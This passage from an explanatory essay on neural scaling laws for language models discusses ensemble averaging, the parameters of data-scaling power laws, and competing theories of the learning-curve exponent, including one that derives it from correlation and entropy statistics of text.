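| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter networks, averaged | 3.34 |
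| The same, with training settings chosen for averaging | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

These values are extrapolated from a few model sizes, but the main effects don't depend on the extrapolation. Three averaged networks of 300 million parameters already beat the 3.43 that the fit gives for a single network of unlimited size.

Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why averaging helps. They analyse a linear model with random features, trained repeatedly on the same examples, and split its test error into a part shared by all models in an ensemble and a part that varies with each model's random features. When there are as many parameters as examples and the labels have no noise, the shared part stays bounded, while the varying part eventually grows as the square root of training time. Averaging E models divides the varying part by E. As in the plateau formula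 of Geiger and colleagues, where the random start played a similar role to the random features, averaging removes the error that comes from one model's randomness and leaves an error that depends on the data.

That remaining error is large. According to the fit above, enlarging a 300-million-parameter network without limit would lower its loss by about 0.17. Doubling the training text would lower the loss of 3.43 by about 0.22, if the fitted learning curve of Kim and colleagues is right.

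Much of the gain doesn't require a larger network. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks to generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this text and the original. The single network's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best network of the same size trained in the usual way. Both started from the same 200 million tokens of human text.

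### Three numbers in a scaling law

In *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and co-workers reported that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power spent on training, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For data, researchers now usually fit the form

L(P) = L∞ + A P^(−β),

where P is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is the prefactor and β is the learning-curve exponent.

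Some loss is irreducible because even a perfect predictor can't know whether a story's next word will be "dog" or "cat" when the author could have chosen either. If a method would learn perfectly from unlimited text, its irreducible loss L∞ is the entropy of the text, so a theory should be able to get it from the text alone. The exponent determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as P grows, and the prefactor determines its size at a given P.

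For their three main recipes, Kim and colleagues found exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. With β = 0.235, halving the excess loss takes about 19 times as much text. The recipes differed mainly in the prefactor. If two learning curves have the same floor and exponent but prefactors A₁ and A₂, the better method gets by with less data by the constant factor

(A₁/A₂)^(1/β).

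Averaging many large, well-regularised networks lowered the excess loss by about a third, roughly the same reduction as training on five times as much text would give. A theory that predicts only β would not predict this reduction, or whether a model's loss at a billion tokens is 3 or 5.

The fitted values are somewhat uncertain. Kim and colleagues used only four amounts of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and some of the losses were themselves extrapolations. The floor and the exponent are also hard to estimate separately. With a floor of 1.93 and β = 0.235, a loss of 3.75 at 200 million tokens falls to about 3.05 at 1.6 billion. A power law with no floor, drawn through the same two points, has an exponent of only about 0.10, so exponents from papers that treat the floor differently can't be compared directly.

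The exponent for parameters varies even more. Kim and colleagues found 1.02 in their own fit, compared with the 0.34 they quote from the Chinchilla study. The two exponents apply to different situations, because Kim and colleagues held the text fixed, repeated it and retuned the regularisation for every model size.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of held-out code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. These rates aren't scaling exponents, because the losses are plotted against release date, which doesn't separate the effects of more data, more parameters and better methods.

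### Four explanations of the exponent

One group of theories derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. If the data fill a d-dimensional surface, the spacing between neighbouring examples shrinks as P^(−1/d). A network that approximates a smooth target with straight pieces makes errors proportional to the square of the spacing, so its squared error falls as P^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan connected test error with intrinsic dimension in this way in 2020. An exponent of 0.235 would correspond to a dimension of about 17. The theory fits photographs badly. ImageNet's estimated dimension of 50 gives an exponent of 0.08, while image classifiers reached 0.3 to 0.5. This comparison is rough, since the measured exponents are for classification error. The random-label experiments also showed that dimension can't determine the exponent without an assumption about the target.

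Kernel theory does include the target. From P examples, a kernel learns roughly its top P modes. If the k-th mode holds a share of the target's power proportional to k^(−a), the power in the unlearned modes scales roughly as P^(−(a−1)). The error shared between models scales the same way in the theory of Yang and colleagues. An exponent of 0.235 would need a = 1.235. This account has the best record where it applies, since it predicts the learning curves of kernel regression on digits and photographs. But it takes a as given, and a depends on the kernel as well as the data. Language models learn their features during training, so it isn't clear which kernel to use.

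Michaud and co-workers proposed in 2023 that a model learns separate skills, or "quanta", in order of how often the data call for them. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)), and that a model acquires a skill after seeing it some fixed number of times. With P tokens it acquires about P^(1/(1+s)) skills. The rest of the skills cause a loss proportional to

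P^(−s/(1+s)).

If a network can instead hold only a number of skills proportional to its parameters, the loss falls as N^(−s). The theory thus connects two exponents that researchers measure separately. Chinchilla's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.23 to 0.24 that Kim and colleagues found. But the parameter exponent they found, 1.02, would imply a data exponent of 0.50, which is far too high. A defender of the theory could reply that with so little text, the larger networks were making fewer random errors on common skills rather than learning rarer ones.

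Theorists have proved that this mechanism produces power laws in several simplified settings, including one where a network must learn many separate parity tasks. But it isn't the only possible source of them. Barkeshli and colleagues reported in 2026 that models trained on random walks on graphs also have power-law learning curves, although nothing in those data follows an explicit power law.

Another explanation, superposition, concerns the network's width. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference between features. If loss is proportional to interference and depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³ and loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34. With depth fixed,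 the exponent would be 1/2. Liu and co-workers showed in 2025 that superposition can produce power laws even when the features themselves don't follow one. Superposition doesn't predict how loss falls with more training text.

The three explanations that concern data each depend on a quantity that is hard to measure in real text: the dimension d, the decay a or the skill frequencies s. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), Łukasz Dębowski tries to start from something easier to observe, Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank. Under explicit assumptions, this law implies power-law growth of the vocabulary, then power-law growth of information as passages get longer, and finally a scaling law for models. The question then becomes why the information in language grows in this way.

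### An exponent calculated from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. It extends an idea from the random hierarchy model, that a network can use a correlation once there is enough data for it to be distinguished from sampling noise.

The first property is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, take the probability that they occur n positions apart and subtract the probability expected if they were unrelated. The result is a large table, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance. In the texts they studied, it falls roughly as n^(−c). (They write β for this exponent, which here stands for the learning-curve exponent.)

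With P training tokens, sampling noise in the table is proportional to P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only if n^(−c) is larger than some constant times P^(−1/2). Solving for n gives the greatest distance from which the model can usefully draw information:

n*(P) ∼ P^(1/(2c)).

The second property is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, which is the lowest loss any model could have with that context. Suppose it approaches its limit as

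Hₙ − H∞ ∼ n^(−γ).

If a model trained on P tokens makes good use of everything within its horizon n*(P) and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H at that horizon. Substituting the horizon into the entropy formula gives

L(P) − H∞ ∼ P^(−γ/(2c)), so β = γ/(2c).

The measured values for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are c = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Correlations at twice the distance are 1.84 times weaker, so doubling the horizon takes 2^(1.76), or about 3.4, times as much text. Doubling the horizon lowers the excess loss by about a fifth.

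The derivation requires the model to learn quickly within its horizon. Suppose its avoidable loss on nearer tokens falls as P^(−δ). If δ is smaller than γ/(2c), this slower decay dominates and β equals δ instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen in shallow networks and kernel methods, which suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context gets longer. For a GPT-2-style transformer trained on TinyStories, they estimated δ at each context length up to 12 tokens, and it was always larger than γ/(2c).

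### Predicted and measured

There are 8,192ⁿ possible contexts of n tokens, too many to estimate the entropies by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues trained language models on more and more text and recorded the loss at each context length. For short contexts the loss settled on a limiting curve, which they took as an estimate of Hₙ. They computed the correlations directly from token counts. Then they measured the learning curves by training new models from scratch on different amounts of text, and checked that larger models wouldn't have done better.

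| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured β, first five points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured β, longest range fitted | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The formula correctly predicts that models learn more slowly from WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, than from the simple stories in TinyStories. The predicted and measured exponents agree well, but the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts downwards as the fit includes larger training sets, until it barely overlaps with the prediction.

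A more detailed test plots a separate learning curve for the loss at each context length n. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of text by n^(2c) should make the curves coincide, and for GPT-2-style models on both texts they nearly do. A single matching slope could more easily be luck. But for LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, the curves coincide best with c near 0.65, which is outside the measured range. The formula would then give β = 0.25, which doesn't match the learning curve, while the β from the original c still does. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain this.

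The formula has no free parameters, but someone has to choose the range over which to measure each exponent. For WikiText, γ comes from only three points, because only the shortest contexts had clearly settled. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond, and c describes the first, which was the relevant one for these experiments because their horizons reached a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of 100,000 or more, so different exponents could matter for them.

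Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ and the measured β to the loss itself, without subtracting the floor, H∞. If the loss is the entropy at the horizon, leaving in the floor reduces both apparent exponents by the same proportion at a given loss, so the formula still connects them and can still be tested. But 0.185 and 0.141 can't be compared with the 0.23 to 0.24 of Kim and colleagues, who did subtract a floor. A floor would also make the apparent exponent fall as the loss falls, as it did for TinyStories.

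The theory predicts the scaling law's β but not its other two numbers, and it takes the statistics of language as given. But it calculates the slope of a language model's learning curve from measurements on the text, which the other explanations haven't done.

### Does language follow these power laws?

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used four language models to estimate how much information two neighbouring passages of equal length share. For books and scientific papers, the shared information grew as a power of the passage length over three orders of magnitude, with exponents between 0.56 and 0.66. If entropy approaches its limit as n^(−γ), the shared information should grow as n^(1−γ), so these exponents correspond to γ between 0.34 and 0.44. The limit itself cancels out of this calculation. With these values of γ and c = 0.9, the formula gives β between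 0.19 and 0.24, which reaches the exponents of Kim and colleagues. The three measurements come from different collections of text, so the agreement is encouraging but isn't a test of the formula.

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) found that in ten collections of text, the influence of earlier context on prediction falls with distance as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.04. With an exponent of 1, the tokens from 10 to 100 positions back contribute as much in total as those from 100 to 1,000. The statistic differs from Cagnetta and colleagues' correlations, but it also suggests that context doesn't stop being useful at any particular distance.

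Other results raise doubts about the entropy law. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) compared two formulas for how the information in a passage grows with its length. A power of the length grew too fast for long passages, and a power of the logarithm of the length fitted better. If the same is true of the text that models train on, γ isn't a constant, and a prediction based on short contexts will fail at longer ones.

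*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives a power-law decline in loss from a reader's remaining uncertainty about the grammar that generated a text. The predicted curve fits the measured losses of most models and texts well. For Qwen and Llama models, however, the loss at first falls faster than a power law, and it is still falling at the longest contexts, where the predicted loss has nearly levelled off.

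### Different architectures, similar losses

If the exponent comes from the text, changing the network should have little effect on it. The 2020 scaling-law paper reported that varying width and depth over a wide range had minimal effects. In the experiments of Cagnetta and colleagues, the same limiting entropy curve appeared with GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers, with Mamba, which doesn't use attention, and with infini-gram, which predicts from counts of token sequences. Simon and colleagues list shared inductive biases and internal representations among the regularities that have appeared as engineers settled on common practices.

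Models with similar loss are guaranteed to make similar predictions only when that loss is close to the floor. The excess loss measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones, so two models with almost no excess loss must nearly agree. If each is within 0.02 nats of the floor, the probabilities they assign to any set of possible next tokens differ by at most 0.2 on average. Further from the floor, two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

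Kim and colleagues' networks had the same architecture and training text and differed only in their random starts and the order of the data, yet they made different mistakes. Averaging them lowered the loss from 3.57 to an estimated 3.34, which could not have happened if they had all learned the same function. So when a network trains repeatedly on a small amount of text, a good part of what it learns depends on its random start and the order of the data.

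To compare the contributions of data and models, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold, and better architectures, optimisers and other changes to the recipe improved it 3.7-fold. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because loss on one text isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different text. They also used far less computing power than a commercial developer would. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is still considerable, and the better data came from people learning how to filter and select text.

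Architecture still matters. On photographs, convolution changed how much a network gained from each additional example. The language models in these comparisons mostly use designs refined over years of trial and error, and a shallow network or a fixed kernel would probably do much worse. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep architectures shares the exponent set by the text, while the prefactor varies within the class, but they don't regard that exponent as a limit on all possible learners. Their theory matches how transformers learn from artificial hierarchical data, but convolutional networks can learn from fewer examples than it predicts because they apply the same filters at every position.
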